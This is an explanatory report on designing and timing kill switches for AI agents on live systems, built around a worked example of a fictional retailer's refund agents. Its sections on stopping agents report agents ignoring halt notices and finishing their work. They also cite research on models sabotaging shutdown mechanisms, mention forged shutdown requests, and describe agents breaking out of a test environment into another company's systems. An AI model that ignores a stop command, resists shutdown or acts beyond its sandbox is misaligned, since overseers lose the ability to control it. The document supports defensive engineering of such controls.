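# Kill switches for systems that AI agents touch: measuring how fast they work and checking telemetry before release

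## What is checked before an agent is let loose on a live system

A kill switch for an AI agent is a prepared way to stop the agent's actions, or to turn off a change it made, without building and deploying new software. Companies now let agents pay out money, write to databases and ship code. Before doing so, a company can trigger the switch and time how long the agent's work continues to have effects. It can also compare its telemetry (the logs, traces and metrics that show operators what a system is doing) with what the agent did. Without this second check, nobody can tell whether the switch worked.

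### Agents and the systems they touch

An agent consists of a language model and the software around it, which engineers call the harness. The model can only take in and produce text. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, gives the definition as agent = model + harness, an equation that a series of articles from the software company LangChain made popular early in 2026. For example, Anthropic's documentation for its programming tool, cited in *What makes a harness a harness* (2026), describes Claude Code as the harness and Claude as the model inside it.

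*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes how a model and its harness work in a loop. The model reads its context, which is the text the harness has given it, and writes more text. When the new text contains a tool call (a request in a fixed format, for example to search the literature), the harness carries out the request and adds the result to the context, and the model continues writing. The loop is the same when the tool call is a request to refund $40 on an order. The model only writes the request, and the harness makes the payment.

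Such a loop can run without a person watching each turn. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six cyber security agencies from five countries, adds that some agents create further agents to take over parts of a task. According to *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026), agents now use their tools to send e-mail, open support tickets, modify databases, deploy code and authorise payments.

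A system is agent-touched if an agent can read from it, write to it or operate it, or if an agent has changed its code or configuration. The second case is easier to overlook. For example, a billing program whose rounding rule an agent rewrote last month belongs on the list of agent-touched systems, even if no agent has accessed it since.

An imaginary retailer uses 40 copies of an AI agent, called workers, to handle customer refunds. Each worker reads a customer's request, checks the order and, if the retailer owes the customer money, asks the payment service to send it. The average refund is $40, and each worker issues one every 20 seconds, so together they issue two a second. The retailer has ordinary reasons to want a kill switch. In one scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, for example, an attacker compromises a third-party scheduling component that a support-ticket agent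 relies on, then moves to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

### Promotion

Most teams release an agent, or a change it has written, in stages. They move it from a test environment to production (the live system that customers use), from a few users to many, or from little authority to more. Each of these steps is called a promotion.

A promotion can give an agent more users or let it do more. A talk in the conference notes of AI Engineer (2026) proposed that a new version of an agent's prompt, its standing instructions, should first reach 5% of beta traffic while the team watches how often the agent makes things up and how often it has to pass a case to a person. In *AI in SRE*, Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues describe how Google expands what agents may do in site reliability engineering (SRE), the work of keeping its services running. Their scale runs from level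 0, where people do everything, to level 4, where the agent manages an incident from start to finish. At level 2 the agent can carry out a fix once a person has approved it, and at level 3 it acts alone in well-defined situations. An agent can be at two levels at once. Google's AI Operator, for example, needs approval for critical operations but handles minor incidents by itself.

For the retailer, letting agents issue refunds without a clerk's approval would be a promotion, as would extending the agents from one country's customers to all its customers.

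### An agent that acts and a change that runs

A kill switch can halt an agent that is acting now, or disable something an agent wrote that now runs without it. The Google paper describes a separate mechanism for each. To stop active agents, an engineer sends an emergency command to a "Red Button" endpoint. The command can pause every agent action in progress, block new ones, or withdraw the whole fleet's permission to act without approval. Papapanagiotou and colleagues call the pause instant but do not report a measurement of its speed.

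For faulty code they recommend feature flags, settings that switch a piece of code on or off while the program runs. The older remedy, a rollback, restores the program's previous version. That worked well enough when changes were few, but when agents submit dozens in quick succession, rolling back a bad change may also remove the bug fixes and security patches that came after it.

Suppose a coding agent at the retailer makes an error while rewriting the rule that caps a refund at the price of the order. If the company halted all its agents, the faulty rule would still run on ordinary servers and approve excessive refunds for anyone who asked, including human clerks. The company could switch off the rule by its flag, but the coding agent could then write another. A team that has tested only one of these switches may not know whether the other works.

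*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) questions both kill switches and rollbacks. A kill switch that trips on certain events requires someone to have foreseen those events, which is hard when agents face novel situations. A rollback requires a safe state to return to, and an agent whose actions are irreversible may have left none. A person can press a manual kill switch without having predicted the problem, but only if they notice it. Neither an automatic nor a manual switch can undo irreversible actions. If an agent has been issuing refunds, a switch can prevent more of them but can't recover the money already sent.

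### What the measurements measure

The term "kill switch" is used loosely. In political debate it mostly means a way to shut down the most powerful AI models. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* describes a bill before the US Congress that would require the developers of those models to maintain one. The retailer needs only a switch for its own 40 workers. In product documentation the term can mean something narrower still. ServiceNow's *Kill Switch in Now Assist AI Agents* describes a feature that looks for records that set off the same agent more than five times in a day. By default it counts a breach when 25 records do so, and it waits for three consecutive days of breach. Then, if the customer has chosen the enforcing mode, it disables the trigger, the event that starts the agent. This is a sensible guard against waste, but it is too slow to rely on when an agent is losing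 the company money.

Researchers' definitions are stricter, but they differ on whether a stop must also end work already under way. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) explains a stop in plain words as a moment after which nothing new starts and open requests for approval close. *AgentStripes* (2026), a scheme for grading how mature an agent is, specifies that a person can halt the agent quickly and that halting "actually stops the ongoing work". A switch could satisfy the first definition even if a refund already on its way to the payment service went through. A useful measurement has to include this in-flight work, meaning the calls, queued jobs, scheduled tasks and delegated tasks already under way when the stop command is sent.

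It therefore has to examine the agent's effects. An effect is a change outside the agent that the agent cannot take back by itself, such as a sent e-mail or a committed database write. Khan places the effect at the commit point, after which the tool cannot revoke the action on its own. This point is reached when, for example, the mail system has accepted the message or the request has captured the payment. A worker that is still deciding on a refund, or whose request is waiting at a gate, has caused no effect.

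The sink is the system where an effect commits. For the refunds, this is the payment service, and also the customer database if the workers note each refund in the customer's record. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026), which uses the word in much the same way, explains why to measure there. It helps when an agent's process exits, or a system revokes its access token or acknowledges a cancellation, but stored tasks and messages between providers can still carry the old authority to a sink and commit effects there.

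Time-to-effect is the time from issuing the stop command to the last effect that the targeted work commits at any sink. It does not depend on when the operator's screen shows "stopped", and it excludes the time someone takes to notice the trouble and decide to act, which can be long. According to Gulf News, OpenAI's rule for its most severe monitoring alerts is to pause the activity unless responders establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Such a wait needs to be measured separately from the switch's delay, because a combined figure doesn't show how long either one took.

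Telemetry coverage is the share of an agent's effects, and of the paths by which it can cause them, that appear in telemetry and that someone can trace to the agent and run responsible. Counting only effects can overstate coverage. If the workers made a thousand refunds through the payment service's usual interface during a test, and the logs recorded them all, coverage of effects would be complete. But the workers might also have permission to submit refunds as a batch file, a path that no log records and that none of them used during the test. Tracing matters because an entry that reads "refund, $40" and names no agent doesn't show which worker sent it. Papapanagiotou and colleagues want every agent to have an identity distinct from any human user's, and a complete record from which authorised people can reconstruct what it did.

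### Why the stop and the records need checking together

When the retailer's operator presses the switch, the dashboard's line for refunds per second falls to zero. The refunds may have stopped, or they may be continuing without reaching the dashboard. In many designs the harness writes the log, so a switch that kills the harness also kills the logging. The line then falls to zero whether or not the refunds have stopped, so it is not evidence of either. Gulf News notes that, in connected services generally, a quiet dashboard can suggest that a problem is over while other systems are still processing earlier instructions. One reason to expect this, according to the Australian Signals Directorate, is that agents do much of their work through tools, which may operate outside the boundary that the monitoring covers.

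If the clocks agree, missing records can only make a switch look faster than it is. The true time-to-effect is t₁ − t₀, where t₀ is the moment of the stop command and t₁ is the moment of the last effect after it. A team working from records can only find the last *recorded* effect, which cannot come later than t₁. Even a log that holds 95% of all refunds could lack every late one, because the effects that outlast a stop are likely to come from handed-over work and side paths, where an agent's own logging is thinnest.

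Records also help when stopping an agent. Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, describes a shutdown controller that looks up what each agent has started or delegated and then cancels it. If task records are incomplete, the controller has trouble stopping only the affected work and may also interrupt unrelated tasks. Lu writes about agents being evaluated in a laboratory, but the retailer also cannot cancel a task it does not know about.

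The operator can check the telemetry against a record that the agent's software does not keep. The payment service, for example, has its own ledger, which keeps recording refunds whatever happens to the harness. If the agents' log ends when the operator presses the switch but the ledger shows refunds after that, the stop was slow and the telemetry has a gap. Lu asks for a similar independent verifier, whose evidence neither the agents nor the software under test can alter. However, the retailer can only check the ledgers of sinks it knows about, and agents sometimes reach others. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents left a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

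### Why before promotion

A team that skips these checks will find out whether its kill switch works during an incident, when customers' money is at risk. Papapanagiotou and colleagues point out that a wrong action by an agent in production can disrupt services immediately, and that the damage can spread further and faster than from a human operator's mistake. Before promoting the agent, the retailer can choose when to test the switch, limit refunds to test accounts, have someone watch the ledger, and repeat the test until the result makes sense.

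*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) examined 1,213 incidents of AI harm and found no stop in roughly eighty percent of them. Where a stop was possible but nobody made one, agentic systems mostly lacked the technical capacity for it, while for informational and economic harms the gap was mostly in legal or institutional authority. Two language models coded the incidents, and a collection of harms tends to leave out cases in which an early stop prevented the harm, so the eighty percent figure is not an estimate of how often switches fail. The finding about agentic systems is more useful to a team deciding what to test.

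Good performance does not show that an agent's kill switch works. The retailer's agents could decide every refund correctly for a month and still have a switch that does nothing. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (2026) argues that behavioural evaluation, compliance with rules and organisational governance each answer only part of the question of whether to release an agent. At the lowest level of a maturity table for agent releases from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, a team can reverse a release only by manually redeploying an older version, and has not tested doing so. That does not count as a kill switch in the sense used here. In another AWS table, teams at the second-highest level run end-to-end emergency drills outside production.

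Even after a pass, Lu requires the checks to be repeated whenever the relevant configuration changes, and a promotion is often such a change. For example, if the retailer gives its workers a new tool for sending gift vouchers, it adds a sink that the last test did not cover.

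## Where a stop can act, and what each kind leaves running

When a model requests a refund, the harness attaches a credential (a secret key that the payment service accepts as proof of permission) and sends the request, often through a gateway, a program that checks each call before forwarding it. The request then crosses the network to the payment service. An operator can intervene at any of these points, though each kind of stop leaves something running. Only an instruction to the model depends on the agent's cooperation.

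| Where the stop acts | What the command changes | What it ends | What can keep running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to the model | The text the model reads | Nothing by itself | Everything |
| Agent's runtime | Whether the harness takes another turn | New tool calls from that loop | Requests already sent, scripts, queued jobs |
| Feature flag | A setting that a program reads | One piece of code | The agent and all other code |
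| Credentials | Which keys a sink accepts | New calls that use the key | The agent, and work under other keys |
| Gateway | Which calls go through | Traffic on that route | Calls by other routes, local work |
| Network | Which connections a machine can open | New traffic out of the machine | Local programs, work handed to other systems |
| Hardware | What a separate processor lets through | The agent's access to its model, tools or data | Agents on other machines, work handed on |

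### Asking the agent to stop

The simplest stop is a message telling the agent to stop. It only adds text to what the model reads, so the outcome depends on what the model writes next. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) measured how often agents comply.

In the main experiment, an agent logged in to a server to run a routine health check. Its only tool ran commands, and it had to report on disk space, memory, load and the busiest programs, then write a summary. After the agent's first or second command, Munirathinam delivered a halt, which was a notice telling any automated agent to issue no further commands and return control to its operator. In 20 trials the notice appeared at the end of the command's output, where a server could place it. In another 20 it arrived as a message in the conversation. The trials were split equally between OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini,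 and a further 20 ran with no halt. An agent counted as stopped only if it ran no more commands.

None of the 40 agents stopped. On average they ran about 2.5 further commands, nearly all the work that remained. The channel affected only whether they noticed the halt. No agent mentioned it when it came in the command output. All 20 agents that received it in the conversation did, but they tended to finish the check and write the summary before adding that someone had asked them to stop.

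On the same server, with the halt in the command output, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 trials (a 95% confidence interval of 56% to 94%), while GPT-4o-mini again stopped in none. Agents were also more likely to stay off a server than to stop a task they had started. When a login notice prohibited automated access, four models withdrew in 66 of 80 trials, and GPT-4o-mini withdrew in all 20 of its trials.

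The health check was short and changed nothing on the server. The measure also can't distinguish an agent that ignores a stop from one that is finishing its work. That distinction matters little to the retailer, because a worker that issues two more refunds while finishing has still paid out $80.

The models were already old when the paper appeared; OpenAI had released GPT-4o in 2024. A later test in the same paper, on a simulated task, included Anthropic's more recent Claude Sonnet 5. In that test, Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in all 20 trials, but the other five models, including Claude Sonnet 5, each stopped in at most 5 of 20.

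*ShutdownMod* (2026) tests whether seven models comply with shutdown requests on three collections of software-engineering tasks. It also includes forged requests, which an agent should ignore. Forgeries matter because anyone who can put text in front of an agent can try to stop it. The paper cautions that models that ignore simple forgeries might accept subtler ones. It does not test whether an agent would try to prevent the operator from sending a request.

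Researchers disagree about how readily agents resist shutdown. Munirathinam cites an earlier study in which Schlatter and colleagues warned models in the middle of a task that their environment was about to shut down. Some models sabotaged the shutdown mechanism, in up to 97% of trials, even under explicit instructions to allow it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that most of that study's results for twelve of the thirteen models could count as evidence against widespread resistance, and that clearer instructions weaken the effect. An operator doesn't need to settle this. Since some models ignore a shutdown request, for whatever reason, the operator can send one first but still needs a stop that doesn't depend on the model complying.

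### Ending the loop, or switching off the code

A stop in the runtime takes the choice away from the model. Munirathinam built an interceptor, software around the agent's loop that reads every tool result and ends the loop when it finds a halt notice, before the model can act again. The interceptor stopped the agent in all 120 trials across six models and never triggered in 60 trials without a halt. On the same task, agents given only the notice stopped in 28 of 120 trials and took 195 further actions in total.

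Munirathinam acknowledges that the perfect score follows from the design, because the interceptor is built to stop the loop whenever a notice arrives. The trials show that the software handled the ways six real models call tools, but not what happens to work outside the loop.

Ending an agent's loop can leave considerable work running. Suppose a refund worker has written and started a script that pays 300 customers. The script is a separate program, so it may continue after the operator ends the loop. A refund request that has already left the machine will also go through. Some runtimes automatically restart a worker when it exits, so the operator must block the restart as well. Even inside the loop, a framework's cancel command may report success before the work has ended.

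A feature flag takes effect only when the program next reads the setting. If the retailer turns off the flag for its faulty refund cap, refunds that have already passed the faulty check still go ahead.

The retailer could also put the refund tool behind a flag, so that its workers can keep reading orders and answering customers while the tool is off. This works only if the code that sends the refund checks the flag. If the harness only adds a line to the model's instructions saying that refunds are unavailable, the model could still send one.

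### Withdrawing keys and refusing calls

When an operator revokes a credential, the agent keeps running but the sink should refuse its calls. Some services don't, because they accept a key until it expires without checking whether it has been revoked. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) describes a system that avoids this problem by looking up the state of the kill switch each time the agent asks permission to act. A stop then applies to the next action, even if the key has hours left to run. This adds a check to every request, so the check has to add little overhead. The paper adds that operators hesitate to use a slow switch.

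Revoking a credential cuts off access for everything that uses it. If all 40 refund workers share one payment key, the retailer can't revoke it for worker 17 alone, and revoking it may also lock out the clerks' own software. In IT Brew, Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert recommends listing all agents, dividing them into small groups and giving each workload its own identity, so that an existing cloud platform can withdraw its access separately.

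A gateway can refuse calls without changing the credentials, but it governs only the tools whose calls pass through it, as *aiAuthZ* (2026) points out. A worker might have an approved refund tool behind the gateway and a built-in command line that can contact the payment service directly. A stop at the gateway would block the refund tool but leave the command line able to reach the payment service.

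*aiAuthZ* offers three remedies. The weakest is a program that scans the agent's configuration and raises an error if it finds built-in tools that overlap with the gateway's. A stronger one puts the agent on an internal network whose only exit is the gateway, with no access to the host machine's files. The strongest keeps every secret key on the gateway. The agent writes a placeholder where the key would go, and the gateway fills in the real key once it has authorised the call. A worker that reaches the payment service another way then has no key, so the retailer can refuse a worker's calls and remove its access to credentials in one step.

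Some commercial gateways sit between the agent and its model. MuleSoft, which sells software for connecting business systems, offers an Agent Kill Switch that works this way. When an operator quarantines an agent, all of the company's model gateways block its traffic, and neighbouring agents reject its requests. The agent loop can't take another turn without a model, but the script with 300 refunds can still finish. MuleSoft claims that a hard stop cuts traffic "immediately" and makes automatic retries harmless, but its announcement includes no measurements of either.

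At launch, the AI Kill Switch from the security company CrowdStrike (2026) also terminates agents at a gateway. It blocks a terminated agent from starting again and, according to CrowdStrike's press release, cuts it off from the corporate network. Termination on the endpoint, the computer where the agent runs, is due later.

The delay matters because, according to CrowdStrike, tools that watch only the network can't stop an agent's action, which executes on the endpoint. CrowdStrike also says these tools detect nothing when an agent uses a model stored on the same machine. If so, a local agent could escape the part of the switch that is ready now. CrowdStrike claims the termination happens "in real time".

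### Cutting the network, and stopping from separate hardware

A network stop blocks connections, whichever tool or key the agent uses. OpenShell, NVIDIA's open-source software for running agents in isolation, can be used for this. According to NVIDIA, every outgoing connection from the isolated environment passes through a proxy that checks the destination, the port and the program making the call. The proxy refuses the connection unless a policy allows that combination. The only built-in exception is the route to a managed model.

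If the retailer withdrew all the policies for a worker, the worker could still consult its model and change files on its own machine, but it could not open a new connection to the payment service. The proxy checks when a program tries to connect, so the retailer would need to find out whether a connection that is already open would stay open after the policies are withdrawn.

An agent that gains control of its own machine may also be able to disable software running there. According to NVIDIA (2026), Sentry runs on a separate processor, BlueField-4, which the agent cannot reach. In NVIDIA's design, this processor sits on the machine's only path to the model. It inspects both the traffic between the agent and the model and the memory in which the agent is running, so it does not rely on the agent's own account of its behaviour.

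NVIDIA says that Sentry can contain an agent within milliseconds. That figure refers to when Sentry isolates the agent, which may be well before the last effect at a sink. Sentry cannot stop a refund waiting in another company's queue. It also requires supported hardware, as Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026) notes, so a retailer whose workers run on ordinary rented servers cannot use it. Gulf News' *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue* calls it a safety net and adds that it enforces boundaries set in advance. A refund worker might overpay customers through its permitted tool without crossing any of those boundaries.

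The company that supplies the model also has a switch. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists its options as slowing a customer's access, suspending the customer, withdrawing a version of a model and, in a catastrophe, closing the whole platform. The retailer can't control most of these options, so they are of limited use to it. They also affect only that supplier's model, so a harness that switches to another supplier when the first is unavailable would keep running.

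A supplier may also stop agents that have done nothing wrong. Perez says that in June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, including companies whose agents relied on them.

### When the switch is out of reach

Many of these stops depend on a service that records whether an agent may continue. If the service crashes or the network between it and the agent fails, the agent's software can either let the agent continue (failing open) or stop it (failing closed), depending on how it was designed.

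Failing open keeps the business running, but the workers won't receive a stop command during the outage. The outage may also have the same cause as the emergency, for instance if a runaway agent floods the network with requests and takes down the switch service. Failing closed avoids this, but every fault in the switch service then stops all 40 workers, even when they are working correctly. A system that checks the switch before each action is especially exposed, since even a brief outage affects every refund attempted during it.

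Munirathinam's software contains both choices. It fails closed when it cannot parse a notice, treating the notice as an order to stay out. The version for Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across many machines, fails open. An agent's request to change something goes first to a checking service, and if that service doesn't reply within a short time, Kubernetes proceeds without it. Munirathinam chose this so that a broken checker could not freeze the whole cluster of machines. That is sensible for a notice that asks agents to withdraw voluntarily, but in a kill switch it would let anyone who disabled the checker disable the stop as well.

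The system in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* refuses any action that no policy permits. This is a separate safeguard that covers actions the rules don't mention, but a team still has to decide what happens when the rules can't be read.

As a compromise between failing open and failing closed, the retailer could give each worker permission for 30 seconds at a time and have it stop if it can't renew that permission. Refunds would then continue through a short interruption but halt during a longer one. In the worst case, the workers, at two refunds a second, would start about 60 more, worth $2,400, after the operator pressed the switch. A shorter permission would reduce that sum but make needless stops more likely.

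The right choice when a worker can't reach the switch can differ from one tool to another. The retailer risks little by letting the worker look up an order. Letting it send a refund is harder to justify, because a customer can wait an hour for the money but the retailer may never recover a mistaken payment.

### Whether one switch is too blunt

Critics object that a kill switch does more harm than the agent it stops. In TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, an executive at the software company ThoughtSpot argues that large organisations run thousands of connected models, agents and outside services. Shutting them all down because one agent misbehaves would also halt everything else that shares the same infrastructure. The executive recommends revoking that agent's keys, or its access to a particular database, while the rest of the business keeps running. That requires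 a map of what each agent can reach, which few organisations have.

According to the Finnish technology site ETN, the security company Check Point distinguishes an agent that an attacker has hijacked from one that pursues its own task too stubbornly, for example by deleting files that are in its way. Check Point wants an automatic and immediate stop for the hijacked agent, since people can't react quickly enough. It considers the stubborn agent much more common, and stopping that agent also ends useful work, such as a half-finished software migration. People will find ways around security tools that interrupt their work too often.

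Check Point's alternative is to steer the agent and keep a kill switch as a last resort. Software compares each action the agent plans with its assigned task, allows safe actions, blocks dangerous ones and suggests a safer way to proceed. In the company's own research trials, which did not test a product, suggesting a safer action prevented attacks about as well as blocking alone, and agents completed their tasks almost as often as they did with no protection.

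The TechRadar author makes a good argument against having only a company-wide switch. But revoking one agent's keys is also a prepared way to end its actions, so it is a kill switch in the sense used here, with a narrow scope. Steering is a real alternative because the agent keeps working, but it relies on the software judging every action correctly, and a mistaken refund can look exactly like a proper one. If the steering software approves the mistake, the retailer still needs a way to stop the worker.

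A stop can be as narrow as a single run or as wide as the whole fleet. The retailer could end one worker's handling of one customer's request, turn off the refund tool for everybody, quarantine worker 17 or halt all 40 workers. MuleSoft's stops can likewise cover a single request, a session, an individual agent or everything a customer runs. According to Help Net Security's *JetStream Security enables on-demand shutdown of compromised AI agents* (2026), JetStream's product withdraws one agent's permissions without changing other agents' permissions.

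An operator can use a narrow stop only if they know which agent to stop. In Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it's now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, Ariel Parnes of the security company Mitiga says the hard part is knowing this in time and being able to prove afterwards what the agent did. Suppose the retailer knows that one of its 40 workers is paying people who are owed nothing, but needs five minutes to find out which. In that time the faulty worker issues about 15 refunds, worth $600. Halting the whole fleet would prevent them, but would also delay about 585 proper refunds by a few minutes. That is probably a good trade for refunds, but it would be a poor one if the same fleet also approved payments at the checkout, because customers who have to wait may leave.

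Restoring a stopped agent can cause errors because the rest of the business keeps running during the freeze. Vendors say a mistaken stop does little harm because the operator can reverse it. MuleSoft says its Restore command returns an agent to the exact state it was in before the freeze, so a false alarm causes only seconds of downtime. But if a clerk pays a waiting customer by hand while worker 17 is in quarantine, the restored worker may still have that refund as its next step and pay it again. The worker needs to check the order's current status before it continues.

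## How long a stop takes, from the command to the last effect

At noon the retailer's operator sends a stop command, and a second later the console lists all 40 workers as stopped. The console has only acknowledged the command, meaning that some piece of software has received it. The payment service's ledger records the last refund 53 seconds after noon, and that delay is the time-to-effect.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes contracts under which a company can withdraw an agent's legal authority. The proposal would timestamp both the withdrawal and the moment the agent stops, and measure the interval between them. For the retailer, the second timestamp should come from the payment service's ledger.

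An agent's work can reach a sink by several paths, such as the refund tool, a script or a queue. For each path p, let dₚ be the time from the command until no new work can start on that path, and let wₚ be the further time that work already started needs to commit its last effect. The time-to-effect T is then the largest sum over all paths to all sinks:

T = maxₚ (dₚ + wₚ)

Suppose the stop reaches the refund tool after 5 seconds and the payment service needs another 2 seconds to complete a refund. That path takes 7 seconds. If a worker has also started a script that pays 300 customers, one per second, and the stop doesn't reach the script, that path takes up to 300 seconds, and so does the whole stop. Making the refund tool faster would not lower that maximum. If the script repeated every night, the time-to-effect would have no limit.

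The formula gives a ceiling. If a path is idle when the stop reaches it, its last effect came earlier.

### Waiting for 40 workers to check a setting

Many programs get a feature flag's current setting by polling, which means requesting it from a server at regular intervals. The tianpan.co blog post *The Kill Switch With a Latency Budget Your Incident Never Met* gives 60 seconds as the usual default, but it offers no measurements for this or its other delays, so a team should check the interval in its own configuration.

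Suppose each refund worker checks for a stop command every 60 seconds, at a random point in the minute. After the command is sent, a worker may stop almost at once or continue for nearly a minute, with an average delay of 30 seconds. Together the workers issue two refunds a second, so they issue about 60 more, worth $2,400 in total, after the command.

The average delay determines how much money the retailer loses, but the time-to-effect depends on the slowest workers. The slowest one takes almost twice as long as the average to read the setting. If n workers poll at random points in an interval of length L, the expected delay of the last one is L × n/(n + 1). With 40 workers and a 60-second interval, that is 58.5 seconds. The last refund usually goes out a little earlier, at about 53 seconds, because the slowest workers are often between refunds when they read the setting.

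Polling every five seconds cuts the average delay to 2.5 seconds, and only about five refunds, worth $200, go out after the command. The settings server then has to answer eight requests a second instead of one every second and a half, which is still very little work.

These estimates assume that the workers poll at different moments. If a deployment restarts all 40 at once, they may also poll together. With a 60-second interval, if an operator then sends the command just after a poll, every worker keeps running for the full minute, and 120 refunds totaling $4,800 go out. The average over many stops is still 60 refunds, so a team that tries the switch only once or twice could easily miss the bad case.

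A cache between the settings server and the workers adds to the delay, because workers may receive an old copy of the setting when they poll. The same post gives 30 to 60 seconds as typical. If all the workers share a 60-second cache, they wait an average of 30 seconds for it to refresh and another 30 for their next poll, so about 120 refunds go out after the command. Polling every five seconds would shorten only the second wait, reducing the number of refunds to about 65.

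The server can instead push a new setting to the workers over a connection that stays open. According to tianpan.co, this takes between a few milliseconds and a few seconds. If it took one second, two refunds would still go out. But workers also need to poll in case their connection drops, so the worst-case delay is still the polling interval.

### Permissions, tokens and shutdowns

Withdrawing a permission can take longer than changing a flag. In Google's cloud, a program may still be able to use a role after an administrator revokes it, because the change takes time to reach every part of the system. According to Google Cloud's *Access change propagation*, an edit to an access policy usually takes effect in 2 minutes but can take 7 or longer. A change to a group's membership usually takes several minutes but can take hours.

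Google Cloud also says that removing a member from a group is generally slower than adding one. A team that judged its stop by how quickly a new worker gained access would therefore underestimate how long the stop takes. If the refund workers get their permission through a group, the retailer would do better to prepare a stop that edits the policy directly.

A command sent straight to the machines where agents run can arrive much sooner. *Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that contains faults as they spread from one agent to another, with a control program at each of three sites. In pilot runs, 99% of stop commands were confirmed within 187, 329 and 307 milliseconds at the three sites, so the researchers planned for 400. In the main runs, bursts of messages formed queues, and the same measure rose to 2,299 milliseconds at the busiest site, nearly six times the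 planned figure. This suggests that tests on a quiet system can greatly underestimate confirmation times under load.

The confirmation in *Airlock* comes closer to the last effect than most acknowledgements. Each site has a gateway that rechecks an action just before committing it, and the gateway uses the same lock as incoming stop commands. Once a stop command holds the lock, the gateway can't commit any registered action on that path. Actions already committed still go through.

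A team can also stop an agent by letting its access expire. An access token is a credential that a service accepts for a limited time. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) suggests five minutes as an example of a short lifetime. If the refund workers renewed five-minute tokens at random moments, they would keep issuing refunds for two and a half minutes on average after the retailer refused further renewals. In that time they would issue about 300 refunds, worth $12,000.

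The alternative, checking a token every time an agent uses it, adds a network request to every payment. When agents pass tokens on to other agents, the service may also have to check each earlier token in the chain, so longer chains take longer to check.

Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, argues that engineers chose token lifetimes with people in mind. Before a 60-second token expires, a person who makes one request a second can make 60 requests, while an agent that makes 100 a second can make 6,000. Parakhin proposes a credential that expires after a fixed number of operations, n. The agent must then request a new one, and the authority refuses if it has revoked the old one. The agent can therefore perform at most n operations with that credential after the revocation, however fast it works.

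Parakhin simulated an agent that performs 100 operations in each time step and loses its authority at the start. A token valid for 60 steps allowed 6,000 unauthorised operations. A revocation sent directly to the agent over a network with a five-step delay allowed 500, and a limit of 50 operations allowed 50. The simulation involved no real network or service, and its settings determined these numbers, so they illustrate the argument more than they test it.

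At the refund workers' normal speed, an operation limit would be a worse choice than five-second polling. With a limit of three refunds per credential, the fleet could issue up to 120 after a stop, compared with at most 10 with polling. The limit would help if worker 17 got stuck in a loop and began issuing 100 refunds a second. Polling could then let through 500 of them, but the credential would still allow only three, though it would not cap their size. Parakhin acknowledges that a compromised agent could use its remaining operations to do as much damage as possible.

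Shutting down a worker's container, the isolated environment in which it runs, can take time as well. A platform may first send the program a request to exit and kill it only after a grace period. If that period is 30 seconds and the workers don't respond to the request, they issue another 60 refunds before the platform kills them. A worker that handles the request correctly finishes the refund it has started and then exits.

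The table compares these mechanisms on the assumption that the retailer relies on only one of them, that the delay is the longest in the stated range, and that the workers keep issuing two refunds a second throughout.

| How the stop reaches the workers | Delay | Refunds that could follow | Basis for the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct command, system under load | 2.3 seconds | 5 ($200) | 99th percentile measured by Zhan and colleagues |
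| Container shutdown | 30 seconds | 60 ($2,400) | Assumed grace period |
| Flag that workers poll | 60 seconds | 120 ($4,800) | Default according to tianpan.co |
| The same flag behind a cache | 2 minutes | 240 ($9,600) | Upper figures from tianpan.co |
| Token left to expire | 5 minutes | 600 ($24,000) | Example lifetime |
| Edited access policy | 7 minutes or longer | 840 ($33,600) or more | Google Cloud |
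| Removal from a group | Possibly hours | 7,200 ($288,000) an hour | Google Cloud |

None of these delays applies to work that the stop doesn't reach. Suppose worker 9 has queued a batch of 100 refunds that will run 12 minutes after the operator's command, using a token valid for an hour. All 40 workers read the flag and stop within a minute, but the batch still runs at minute 12 and pays out another $4,000. The time-to-effect is 12 minutes, whether the workers poll every 60 seconds or every 5 seconds.

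Revoking worker 9's own credential may not stop the batch either, since the batch may carry a different token. According to *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, some operations no longer check a token when they commit. The retailer has to find the batch and then delete it or revoke the token it carries. The revocation has to take effect within 12 minutes, and a change to a group's membership might take longer than that.

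### The Google Cloud outage of June 2025

A prepared switch can also be slow because it isn't ready when the operators need it. This happened to Google on 12 June 2025, during an outage that affected many of its cloud services. The outage did not involve an AI agent, but Google published an unusually detailed timeline of it. *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), from the status page of Ventrata, a Google customer, reproduces the timeline in full.

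On 29 May, Google added a check to Service Control, the program that decides whether requests to Google's services are authorised and within quota. The new code came with a "red-button" that could turn it off. Engineers released the code one region at a time, but it ran only after a certain kind of policy change, and none occurred during the release. The code also lacked proper error handling and a feature flag. Google believes that with a flag it would have found the fault before the code reached production.

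At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, a policy change with unintended blank fields entered Service Control's database. Copies reached every region within seconds, and Service Control began to crash around the world.

Engineers were investigating within 2 minutes. Within 10, they had identified the cause and started putting the red button in place. It was ready to roll out about 25 minutes after the start, and the rollout was complete within 40. Finding the cause therefore took about 10 minutes, preparing the red button about 15, and rolling it out up to 15.

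Google's report does not explain why the preparation took so long. A team that timed only the rollout would have measured half of this switch's delay. If the retailer's switch took the same 30 minutes, its workers could issue 3,600 refunds, worth $144,000, after the operator decided to stop them.

The red button did not immediately end the outage in the larger regions. As Service Control restarted there, its many tasks all tried to read from the same database and overloaded it. In the us-central1 region, recovery took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes. The retailer could have a similar problem if it restarted all its workers together after a stop.

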